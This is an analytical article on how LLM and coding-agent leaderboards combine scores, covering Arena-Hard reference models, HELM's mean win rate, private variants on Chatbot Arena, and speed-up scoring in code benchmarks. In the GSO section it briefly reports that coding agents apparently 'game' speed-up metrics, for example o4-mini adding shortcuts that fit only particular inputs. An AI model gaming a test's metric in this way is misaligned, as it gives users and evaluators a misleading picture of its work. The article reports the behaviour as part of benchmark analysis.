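Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a leaderboard needs to separate two models. Their sign test ignores prompts where both models get the same verdict against the reference, then checks whether one model does better on significantly more than half of the rest. The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

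| Better model's share of the prompts that separate the two | Separating prompts needed | Total prompts, o3-mini as reference | Total prompts, o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts, so it can reliably detect a 60–40 split but not a 55–45 split, even with the most informative reference. To detect a 55–45 split with an average reference, a test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

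Repeated runs confirm that close models are hard to rank. Yorke ran the same judge, GPT-4.1, three times on the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini, with the judge's randomness setting at zero. On average, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts between two runs. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. But several neighboring models were within about two points of each other, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. If a model moves four places when the reference is swapped, the move could therefore be partly noise.

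Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise avoiding a common reference where possible. Researchers who have improved an existing model should compare the new version with the old one and draw no conclusions about other pairs. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more work than comparing each model with an outside reference. With more models, researchers interested in only a few pairs should compare those directly.

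A leaderboard that has to rank every model should use a mid-ranked model as its reference and publish how often that reference separates the candidates. Its organizers can estimate this in advance from a few prompts. In tests with ten prompts and at least three candidates, the estimates correlated with the full results at .86 or higher.

### A consistent judge can still misrank

A mid-level reference helps on average but doesn't guarantee the right order, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose we could measure the quality of each answer from 0 to 10, and the judge always picked the better one:

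| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean quality | Wins against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | – |
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Model B | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 1 of 3 |

Model A beats the reference on two of the three prompts and model B beats it on one, so A ranks first. But B has the higher mean quality and beats A on prompts 1 and 3. The comparison with the reference misses both of those wins because A and B get the same result on each prompt. Both beat the reference on prompt 1, although B's answer is much better, and both lose to it on prompt 3, although A's answer is very bad.

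The judge is consistent within each prompt, but the totals across prompts are circular. A beats the reference, the reference beats B, and B beats A, each by two prompts to one. This pattern, known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox, arises here because the judge ranks the three models in a different order on each prompt.

In this example, more extreme references would rank the two models correctly. Against a reference with a quality of 3 on every prompt, B wins three times and A twice. Against one with a quality of 8, B wins once and A never does. The official leaderboard fixes the reference, but researchers who run the benchmark for their own papers can choose another. A's developer could pick the reference with a quality of 5, and B's developer the one with a quality of 3. There is no evidence that anyone has chosen a reference this way.

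Arena-Hard's weighting can correct this kind of error because it counts a clear win or loss three times. If the judge treats a gap of four or more points as clear, A has two slight wins and one clear loss against the reference, which is 2 wins to 3 losses after weighting, or 40%. B has one clear win and two slight losses, which is 3 to 2, or 60%, so B now ranks first. But the weight never exceeds three, so even larger gaps add nothing.

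### Why a Bradley-Terry model cannot help

Arena-Hard's developers calculate scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. This is useful when competitors have faced different opponents, because it gives a win over a strong opponent more weight than a win over a weak one. On Arena-Hard, every candidate faces the same opponent, so no such adjustment is needed.

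To prove this, set the reference's strength to 0, which is allowed because only differences between strengths matter. Suppose candidate i wins a share w of its n comparisons with the reference, and let p be the probability of a win that the model predicts. The logarithm of the likelihood of i's results is

n × [w ln p + (1 − w) ln(1 − p)].

Since i has played nobody else, βᵢ appears nowhere else in the calculation. The derivative of this expression with respect to βᵢ is n(w − p), which is zero when p = w. The best-fitting strength is therefore

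βᵢ = ln(w / (1 − w)),

the log-odds of the win rate. A win rate of 50% gives a strength of 0, one of 75% gives 1.10, and one of 90% gives 2.20. Because a higher win rate always gives higher log-odds, the order of the models can't change. Weighting clear wins more heavily changes w but not this argument. The order can change if the organizers add other terms to the model, as Arena-Hard does when it adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

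In the three-prompt example, A's strength is ln 2, or 0.69, and B's is −0.69. The fitted model predicts that A will beat B 80% of the time, but A beats B on only one of the three prompts. The prediction is wrong because the fitted model uses the same strength for A or B against every opponent, and comparisons with one reference can't test that assumption.

### When the judge itself is inconsistent

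A judge can add to the problem if its preferences are circular. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured this with 20 models on AlpacaEval. When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models of clearly different strength, its verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of the prompts, compared with 8.5% for three models of similar strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it compared.

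These figures overstate the inconsistency, because any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. The judge is then labeled inconsistent if it ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, even though a perfectly consistent judge could do the same if the two small differences added up to a noticeable one. Without the tie rule, GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency rate was between 0.2% and 2.9%.

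The order of the answers explains part of the inconsistency, and showing the judge both orders reduced it by 17% to 44% for GPT-4 Turbo. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but more often inconsistent. For the three similar models, the number of prompts with inconsistent verdicts rose from 68 to 153 out of 805. Arena-Hard also asks for reasoning before the verdict, but it uses different judges and prompts.

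Most of this averages out over a whole benchmark. With both orders and repeated calls, the 20 models' overall win rates contained no circular results, but they were not fully consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under that formula, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

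Small discrepancies like this can reorder models with close scores. When each of the 20 models served as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings. This is a strict test, since a swap between two neighbors counts as two changes.

The paper attributes this instability to the judge's inconsistency. But the three-prompt example shows that a consistent judge can also produce it, and strict cycles were rare for GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the instability therefore probably comes from differences between prompts, which a better judge would not remove.

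### Tournaments

The paper's remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other model. A Bradley-Terry model can then adjust for differences between opponents, so its ranking can differ from the one given by any single set of win rates. Compared with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking, the tournament raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from .821 to .863, so 4 more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order. Correcting for length mattered more, raising AlpacaEval's own tau from .632 to .821, while a tournament without length control reached only .684.

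The disadvantage is cost, which grows with the square of the number of models. The paper therefore also proposes an adaptive design called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which works like a binary search:

1. A new model plays a randomly chosen model from the ranking.
2. The organizers update the Bradley-Terry strengths.
3. The new model plays the opponent whose strength is now closest to its own, among those it hasn't yet played.
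4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

The table gives the costs for 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, counting one comparison per prompt for each pairing. The study used four judge calls per comparison.

| Design | Pairings of models | Comparisons | Pairings to add a 21st model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | 19 | 15,295 | 1 |
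| SWIM | 65 | 52,325 | 5 |
| Round robin | 190 | 152,950 | 20 |

SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin, at about a third of the cost. Don-Yehiya and colleagues see such designs as an unwelcome complication and prefer to choose a better reference. That is reasonable for a developer who runs the benchmark often during training, but a public leaderboard that runs each model once can more easily run five pairings.

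In the three-prompt example, a tournament would end in a three-way tie, so B still wouldn't come first. Each model wins one pairing by two prompts to one and loses the other by the same margin. A tournament keeps the ranking from depending on a single opponent, but it still doesn't account for how much better each answer is.

An all-pairs ranking can also depend on how the models' answers were generated. Language models choose their words partly at random, and evaluators can draw separate random numbers for each model or give every model the same ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three models in which this choice changes which one ranks first, even with unlimited samples. The paper's win rate gives no credit for ties. If ties counted as half a win, both methods would give the same ranking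 in that example, because sharing random numbers reduces each model's wins and losses by the same amount.

Tournaments also lose an advantage of the fixed reference, because each new model is another opponent whose results can change the scores of models already on the leaderboard.

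## HELM and Chatbot Arena: scores that depend on who else is listed

HELM's first leaderboards scored each model by comparing it with every other model, so adding a model could change the existing scores. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmarking project at Stanford University. According to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), HELM's original goal in November 2022 was to test all the language models the team had access to, and to measure robustness, fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that HELM chose the mean win rate across model comparisons to avoid averaging numbers on different scales.

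### Mean win rate and the Borda count

The mean win rate is a rescaled version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Each voter ranks the M candidates, and a candidate gets 0 points for last place, 1 for the place above it, and so on up to M − 1 for first place. If we treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, a model's points on a task equal the number of models it beats. Its win rate on the task is that number divided by M − 1. Its total points over n tasks are therefore its mean win rate multiplied by n(M − 1), so the two rules produce the same ranking.

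The two rules can rank models differently only when models tie and the rules treat ties differently. The formula in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* counts a tie as a full win for both models, so a model that ties for first place on every task gets the same score as one that wins every task outright.

### A reversal with five tasks

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks. The organizers then add a third model, C, which comes last on those three tasks and finishes between B and A on the other two.

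| | Win rate on tasks 1–3 | Win rate on tasks 4–5 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, before C joins | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A, after C joins | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, after C joins | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed and C doesn't come first on any task. The mean win rate therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

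The reason is easier to see if we average over opponents instead of tasks. A beats B on three of the five tasks and also beats C on three, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A on only two tasks but beats C on all five, so its average is 70%. B's average is higher because it beats C on more tasks than A does.

Since C does worse than B on every task, it could be a slightly weaker version of B. B's developer could therefore move B into first place by submitting a weaker copy of it, which voting theorists call teaming. A's developer could respond by submitting a weaker copy of A, and A's mean win rate would then be 0.73 and B's would be 0.6.

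On a larger leaderboard, each extra model has less influence, but it can still reorder close rivals. Suppose 22 models are listed and A and B each win half of the tasks against the other. Adding one weaker copy of B would then move B past A if A's lead in mean win rate was less than about 2.4 percentage points. Nobody has shown that a developer did this on HELM.

Reversals also occur in real results without any copies. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on HELM's high-school world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When it added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down the speed ranking. The paper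 found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. Each ranking combined three metrics within one subject, whereas HELM's leaderboard combined many tasks, so the 44 cases don't show how often HELM's overall ranking would change.

### Why HELM switched to mean scores

Stanford CRFM, the research center behind HELM, stopped using the mean win rate for HELM's main ranking on March 20, 2025, when it introduced the HELM Capabilities leaderboard. The new leaderboard ranks models by their mean score on five tests. Four of the tests already produced scores between 0 and 1, and CRFM rescaled the fifth, a rating from 1 to 10, to the same range. CRFM said it made the change because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and because small differences in scores can reverse ranks.

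Results from HELM Long Context, a related leaderboard from September 2025, illustrate both problems. It tests how well 11 models handle very long texts and ranks them by mean score. The table shows the top five and their mean win rates, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without the two Llama 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92.0% | 95.0% |
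| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72.0% | – |

GPT-4.1 mini ranks second by mean score, but Llama 4 Maverick ranks second by mean win rate. A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are listed. Palmyra X5 has a higher mean win rate than GPT-4.1 mini, but removing the two Llama 4 models from the list would put GPT-4.1 mini ahead.

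The second problem shows up on a test in which a model has to find one of several similar passages in a long conversation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214. Gemini's lead of 0.002 over GPT-4.1 gives it two more wins, while Palmyra X5, which scored 0.256, gets only one more win than Gemini for a lead of 0.040. Each test had only 100 questions, so tiny differences are mostly noise.

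Mean scores also have a disadvantage, because tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence. On Long Context, scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 on one question-answering test but only from 0.110 to 0.176 on summarization. The gap between the best and worst models on summarization therefore affects the mean about a fifth as much as the gap on question answering. A large lead on one test can also decide the ranking. On HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of its mathematics score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a mean of 0.674 despite being the best model on two of the five tests.

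Stanford kept the mean score for HELM Arabic in December 2025. The HELM project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Scores that depend on which other models are listed remain common elsewhere. *fev-bench* and *WhatIf-Bench* use mean win rates. MTEB, a benchmark for systems that turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, uses the Borda count, and Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings from votes between pairs of models.

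### Training on benchmark tasks as bribery

The mean win rate has an advantage that Stanford's explanation doesn't mention. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* compares aggregation rules by the number of benchmark tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place.

The paper again treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training a model on a task's data is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up while keeping the others in the same order. The price of a bribe doesn't depend on how far the candidate moves, so the developer might as well take first place on every task it trains on. Voting researchers already knew this problem as shift bribery with all-or-nothing prices.

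Gordienko and colleagues use this link to prove that finding the cheapest winning set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and, when no models tie, under the mean win rate. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

NP-hardness offers little protection in practice, because it concerns the worst case and real leaderboards have few tasks. With 24 tasks there are about 17 million possible sets, which a computer could check one by one. The researchers found the exact minimum for thousands of models with standard optimization software. A developer also doesn't need the set that takes the least effort, since any manageable set that wins will do.

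They therefore also calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would need. Under the arithmetic mean, the best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose the leading model scores 80% on each of five tasks, and its only rival scores 20% on one and 78% on the other four. If the rival trains on its weak task and gets 100%, its average rises from 66.4% to 82.4% and it takes the lead. Under the mean win rate, it would have beaten the leader on only one of the five tasks and would have to train on two more to take the lead.

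The researchers applied four rules to HELM's scores for 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and to the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model needed. Under pairwise majority, a model must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

| Aggregation rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
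|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The figures for the mean win rate are high because the leader of a large board beats nearly every other model on nearly every task. If the leader has a mean win rate of 95%, a model that beats half of the field on every task would need to come first on 90% of the tasks to catch up. Under the arithmetic mean, a model that scores 45% on every task could catch a leader averaging 70% with perfect scores on about 45% of the tasks.

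The calculation favors the developer by assuming that a model gets a perfect score on every task it trains on and that its other scores don't change. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may lower others. Assuming perfect scores probably also exaggerates the difference between the rules, because the arithmetic mean rises with the full gain, while the mean win rate rises only with the number of rivals overtaken. The calculation measures how much training would be needed and doesn't show that any developer did it.

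The developer of a median model is also unlikely to cheat. Developers whose models are already close to the top have more to gain, and the advantage of the mean win rate is less clear for those models. On BIG-Bench Hard, under the arithmetic mean, 0.98% of the models could reach first place by training on at most five tasks, compared with 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, the share was 14% under the arithmetic mean and 5% under both of the other rules. With 22 models, 5% is only the model already in first place, which needs no training.

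Adding models can therefore easily change the rankings under the rule that is hardest to rig by training. In the five-task example, B's developer needed to add only one weaker copy of B. The study doesn't measure this effect because it keeps the list of models fixed. Adding models works best against a close rival. In a field of 22, the middling model described above would need about 190 weaker copies of itself to pass the leader. But a near-copy may cost a developer almost nothing to make, and some leaderboards accept many of them. The 4,507 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard came from only 718 accounts, an average of more than six each.

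Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Pairwise majority avoids it for any two models because it compares them without regard to the others, but it can produce a cycle with no overall winner. Neither leaderboard in the study had a cycle at the top. Organizers who choose the models themselves can worry less about copies and more about training on the test, so the mean win rate suits their leaderboards better than those open to anyone.

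### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed tasks to train on because visitors write their own prompts. A Bradley-Terry model turns visitors' votes into scores. Developers can still influence their rankings by choosing how many models to enter and which scores to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under anonymous names, and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

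Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If the margin of error is about 20 points either way, the standard error is about 10, so the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points above their true level on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above it. New votes after the release would gradually remove this inflation.

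If the versions really differ, the developer also gains by finding the one that voters like best, and new votes won't remove that gain. The size of the total effect is less clear. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary of the simulation, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

The researchers also tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means voters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 52% of the time. Many models score so close together that a lead this small can separate two models by several places.

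LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. LMArena is right about the noise, but this doesn't answer the main criticism, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise. LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had capacity for, and that larger labs submitted more because they developed more models. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew about this option.

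The operators also defended private testing itself. The Decoder quotes them as saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive. That is a reasonable defense, since developers need some way to choose between versions. But it doesn't justify hiding the scores of rejected versions, because readers can't judge a published score without knowing how many attempts it took.

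Meta's large-scale private testing is documented, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of the private versions, so they don't know how much choosing among them helped Meta's ranking.

### Unequal access to votes

A developer with more versions in the Arena also gets more data from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. A Google model and an OpenAI model each appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

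This data can help a developer train for the test. In an experiment, the researchers trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, whose questions also come from the Arena, but brought only limited gains on other tasks. The experiment does not show whether any company's position on the Arena depends on such training.

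The operators also stopped showing some models. The study counted 205 that had almost disappeared from the comparisons without notice, though the official list of retired models had only 47. Removing a model can affect the other models' scores, because the Bradley-Terry method relies on chains of shared opponents to compare models that have never been paired directly. If the remaining comparisons link two groups of models only weakly, the scores of one group relative to the other become unreliable.

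Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, for example three. They also wanted it to treat open and commercial models equally when retiring them.

The Arena has since set stricter conditions for unreleased models. Its policy, last updated on April 30 (Arena, 2026), requires a developer to make a model public within two weeks after its score appears and to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If the developer breaks either rule, the Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules keep companies from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, but a company can still gain an advantage by testing many versions and releasing the best-scoring one unchanged.

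### How near-copies can move other models

Private versions could also affect the ratings of other companies' models, if votes on those versions enter the calculation. Suppose models A and B beat each other equally often. The table shows how often each of them beats the other and two more models, M and N.

| Opponent | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 50% | 50% |
| M | 60% | 50% |
| N | 50% | 58% |
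| Average | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| Average with a second copy of N | 52.5% | 54.0% |

A ranks first until N's developer tests a second, nearly identical version of N. B then overtakes A, because B does better than A against models like N and the comparison now includes two of them. N's developer may have had no interest in how A or B ranked.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't prevent this. If every pair of models gets equally many votes, it ranks the models in the same order as their average win rates. This is because the fitted strengths make each model's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If we add imaginary matches in which each model plays itself and wins half the time, every model faces the same opponents, so predicted wins increase with strength in the same way for every model. A model with more wins must therefore have a higher strength.

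If the Bradley-Terry formula described voters' preferences perfectly, adding copies would change nothing apart from random noise. A's and B's results against M would reflect the same difference in strength as their results against N, so an extra copy of N would not shift the estimate. The risk therefore depends on how far real preferences depart from the formula. Researchers found small departures with an AI judge on AlpacaEval, but the gaps between neighboring models on the Arena are also small. Nobody has yet shown that near-copies changed the order of other models there.

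Organizers could reduce the risk by counting only one model from each developer as an opponent. Gordienko and colleagues did something similar in a check on BIG-Bench Hard, keeping only the best model from each account, and their estimates of how many tasks a developer would have to train on hardly changed.

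## Code benchmarks: speed-up over an existing program

Benchmarks that ask an AI model to write fast code can usually compare its program with an older one, so the score need not depend on which other models are listed. The basic measurement is the speed-up, as in SPEC, but SPEC runs the same programs on different machines, while these benchmarks keep the machine fixed and let the model rewrite the program. The rewritten program may not work, so each benchmark also needs a rule for scoring broken programs.

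### Four ways to score running times

In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, a model writes a kernel (a low-level program for a graphics chip) to replace code written with PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models. The score is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speed-up exceeds a chosen threshold. *AscendGYM* (2026), a similar benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, also reports this measure. With a threshold of 1, a correct kernel that is 1% faster than PyTorch counts the same as one that is 300 times as fast.

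*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 cases in which a human developer sped up well-known software, such as the NumPy library for scientific computing. An AI agent gets the code from before that change and a test to speed up. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent's version is correct and at least 95% as fast as the developer's.

SWE-fficiency has 498 similar tasks but gives partial credit. It divides the agent's speed-up by the human expert's, so a ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert, and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* explains that any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001, and that a failed patch (a set of changes to the code) counts as no change to the original program.

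*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and has no expert's version for comparison. If the supplied program takes time B and the agent's version takes time T, the agent scores 1 − T/B, the share of running time saved. A program that is wrong or no faster scores 0. A 2× speed-up scores 0.5, 10× scores 0.9 and 100× scores 0.99. The benchmark averages these scores over all tasks.

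The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents work on four programs, with these running times in seconds:

| | Original | Expert | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 80 |
| Task 2 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Task 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Task 4 | 100 | 1 | broken | 80 |

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: correct and faster than the original | 50% | 100% | B |
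| GSO: correct and about as fast as the expert | 25% | 25% | tie |
| SWE-fficiency: harmonic mean of ratios to the expert | 0.039 | 0.048 | B |
| Accelerate Bench: mean share of time saved | 29% | 20% | A |
| Geometric mean speed-up, broken program as 1× | 1.61 | 1.25 | A |

B makes every program slightly faster, while A makes large gains on two programs and none on the others. KernelBench's rule rewards B for speeding up every program, and Accelerate Bench's rule rewards A for the size of its gains. GSO's rule gives B nothing for its improvements on tasks 1, 2 and 4, because the expert did better on those tasks.

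The SWE-fficiency score depends almost entirely on task 4. The harmonic mean adds up the reciprocals of the ratios, and each reciprocal is the agent's time divided by the expert's. Leaving task 3 unchanged adds 1.25 to this sum, while leaving task 4 unchanged adds 100. The expert's speed-ups therefore act as hidden weights, and failure lowers the score most on the tasks where the expert found the largest improvement.

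### How a few tasks decide the SWE-fficiency ranking

A task at the 0.001 floor adds 1,000 to the sum. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score 0.33, compared with 1 if it had matched the expert on all 498. A single task similarly lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which led the eight agents in the audit with 0.225. Its ratio on that task was 0.00134, which accounted for 33.6% of its sum. If it had matched the expert on that task, it would have scored about 0.34.

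*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* compared the eight agents' positions on GSO and SWE-fficiency as of April 30, 2026. The two rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently, and GPT-5 was seventh on GSO but second on SWE-fficiency. The benchmarks have different tasks, but their scoring rules account for some of the disagreement. When the researchers applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of disagreements fell to 6.

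They also raised SWE-fficiency's floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one bad task could add no more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight agents changed position. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. The new order is closer to the agents' typical results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a median ratio of 1.006, compared with 0.950 for GPT-5. The researchers don't recommend 0.5 as the correct floor. They think it's reasonable to penalize very slow programs heavily, but note that readers can't tell from the score whether an agent did worse in general or on a handful of tasks.

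Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they tried a similar rule on results for 12 agents from an earlier version of Accelerate Bench. They replaced the expert's speed-up on each task with the best speed-up any agent had reached. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from eleventh place to last. It had failed a task on which the best agent reached a speed-up of 89, and that failure made up about 59% of its sum.

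As with any harmonic mean, developers gain most by fixing their worst results. Improving one task from matching the expert to being ten times as fast removes 0.9 from the sum of reciprocals, while raising one task from the floor to the expert's speed removes 999. This incentive is useful if reliability matters most, but outstanding work barely raises the score of an agent that still has a few bad failures.

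### Speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000

GSO also uses a harmonic mean, but only within a task. Each task has several performance tests, which the benchmark must combine before it can decide whether the agent has matched the expert. Shetty and colleagues justify their choice with a program that gets speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests. The geometric mean is √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10. The harmonic mean is

2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1,000) = 2 / 10.001, or about 0.2.

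If each test originally took one second, the new program takes 10 seconds on the first and a thousandth of a second on the second. Running both takes 10.001 seconds instead of 2, so the new program is about five times slower overall, even though its geometric mean speed-up is ten. As with SPEC, this depends on the workload. If the second test had originally taken far longer than the first, the total time would have fallen sharply.

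Shetty and colleagues say that agents do make such changes and so can "game" the geometric mean, but they support this only with examples. OpenAI's o4-mini added a shortcut to a NumPy text function that worked only for inputs with matching shapes. It also replaced a date-formatting function with a version that was faster for one particular format. Both optimizations are narrow, and the first failed GSO's tests because it did not generalize. But a shortcut for one kind of input usually leaves other inputs about as slow as before, which is much less harmful than making them ten times slower. Shetty and colleagues don't count how often agents made one test much faster and another much slower.

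In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues examined 421 correct programs for which they had separate timings on each input. Of the 342 that were faster overall, 102 were slower on at least one input, but only 28 were more than 5% slower. None of the 107 programs with a total speed-up of at least 2 was slower on any input. Extreme cases like GSO's example seem rare, at least on these tasks.

Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in *KernelGenBench*, a benchmark of 210 kernel-writing tasks. They use the geometric mean because, they argue, equal-factor gains and losses should cancel. If one test runs twice as fast and another half as fast, the arithmetic mean of the speed-ups is 1.25, which suggests an improvement, while the geometric mean is 1. The harmonic mean, which they don't discuss in this example, would be 0.8. They take the geometric mean over each kernel's tests and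 then over the kernels, so a kernel with many tests doesn't get extra weight.

GSO's argument is stronger for deciding whether to accept a patch, because a maintainer would normally reject one that makes an ordinary use of the software ten times slower. But the harmonic mean can still hide a slowdown. Liu and colleagues point out that speed-ups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5, even though the first test became slower. Benchmark makers who want to rule out slowdowns should test for them directly, with a small margin for timing noise. Zang and colleagues' argument is stronger for comparing kernels overall, since nobody knows how often each kernel will run in practice.

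### Broken programs

Suppose an agent makes one program 4 times as fast, slows a second to 0.8 times its original speed and breaks a third. The geometric mean depends heavily on how the benchmark treats the last two:

| Treatment | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Leave out the broken program | 1.79 |
| Count the broken program as 1× | 1.47 |
| Count both the broken and the slower program as 1× | 1.59 |
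| Count the broken program as 0.001× | 0.15 |

KernelGenBench averages speed-ups only over the tasks that a model solves, which can favor models that solve very few. With up to five attempts per task, the small model Qwen3.5-27b solved 11% of the tasks and had an average speed-up of 1.01. Claude Opus 4.6, using the coding tool Claude Code, solved 87% but averaged only 0.78. Zang and colleagues warn readers not to rank models by these averages, because each covers different tasks. A developer could also raise the average by withholding correct but slow programs. In the example, leaving out the second program would raise it from 1.79 to 4. Withholding programs would lower the pass rate, so readers need to see both figures.

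Accelerate Bench and AscendGYM instead count a broken or slower program as 1×, meaning no change. This is sensible if the user tests the new program, finds the fault and goes back to the old one, but the average doesn't show how often that happens. An agent that makes 16 programs four times as fast and breaks another 16 has a geometric mean speed-up of 2, the same as an agent that makes all 32 twice as fast. The average share of time saved is lower for the first agent (37.5% against 50%), but it would still be 37.5% if the agent had left those 16 programs untouched instead of breaking them.

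The effect appears in the real results. Kimi K3 produced 28 correct programs out of 32 and saved an average of 42.5% of the running time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra produced 32 and saved 37.9%. Someone who would have to deal with the consequences of a faulty program might well prefer Terra. Liu and colleagues also publish the number of correct programs, so readers can take it into account.

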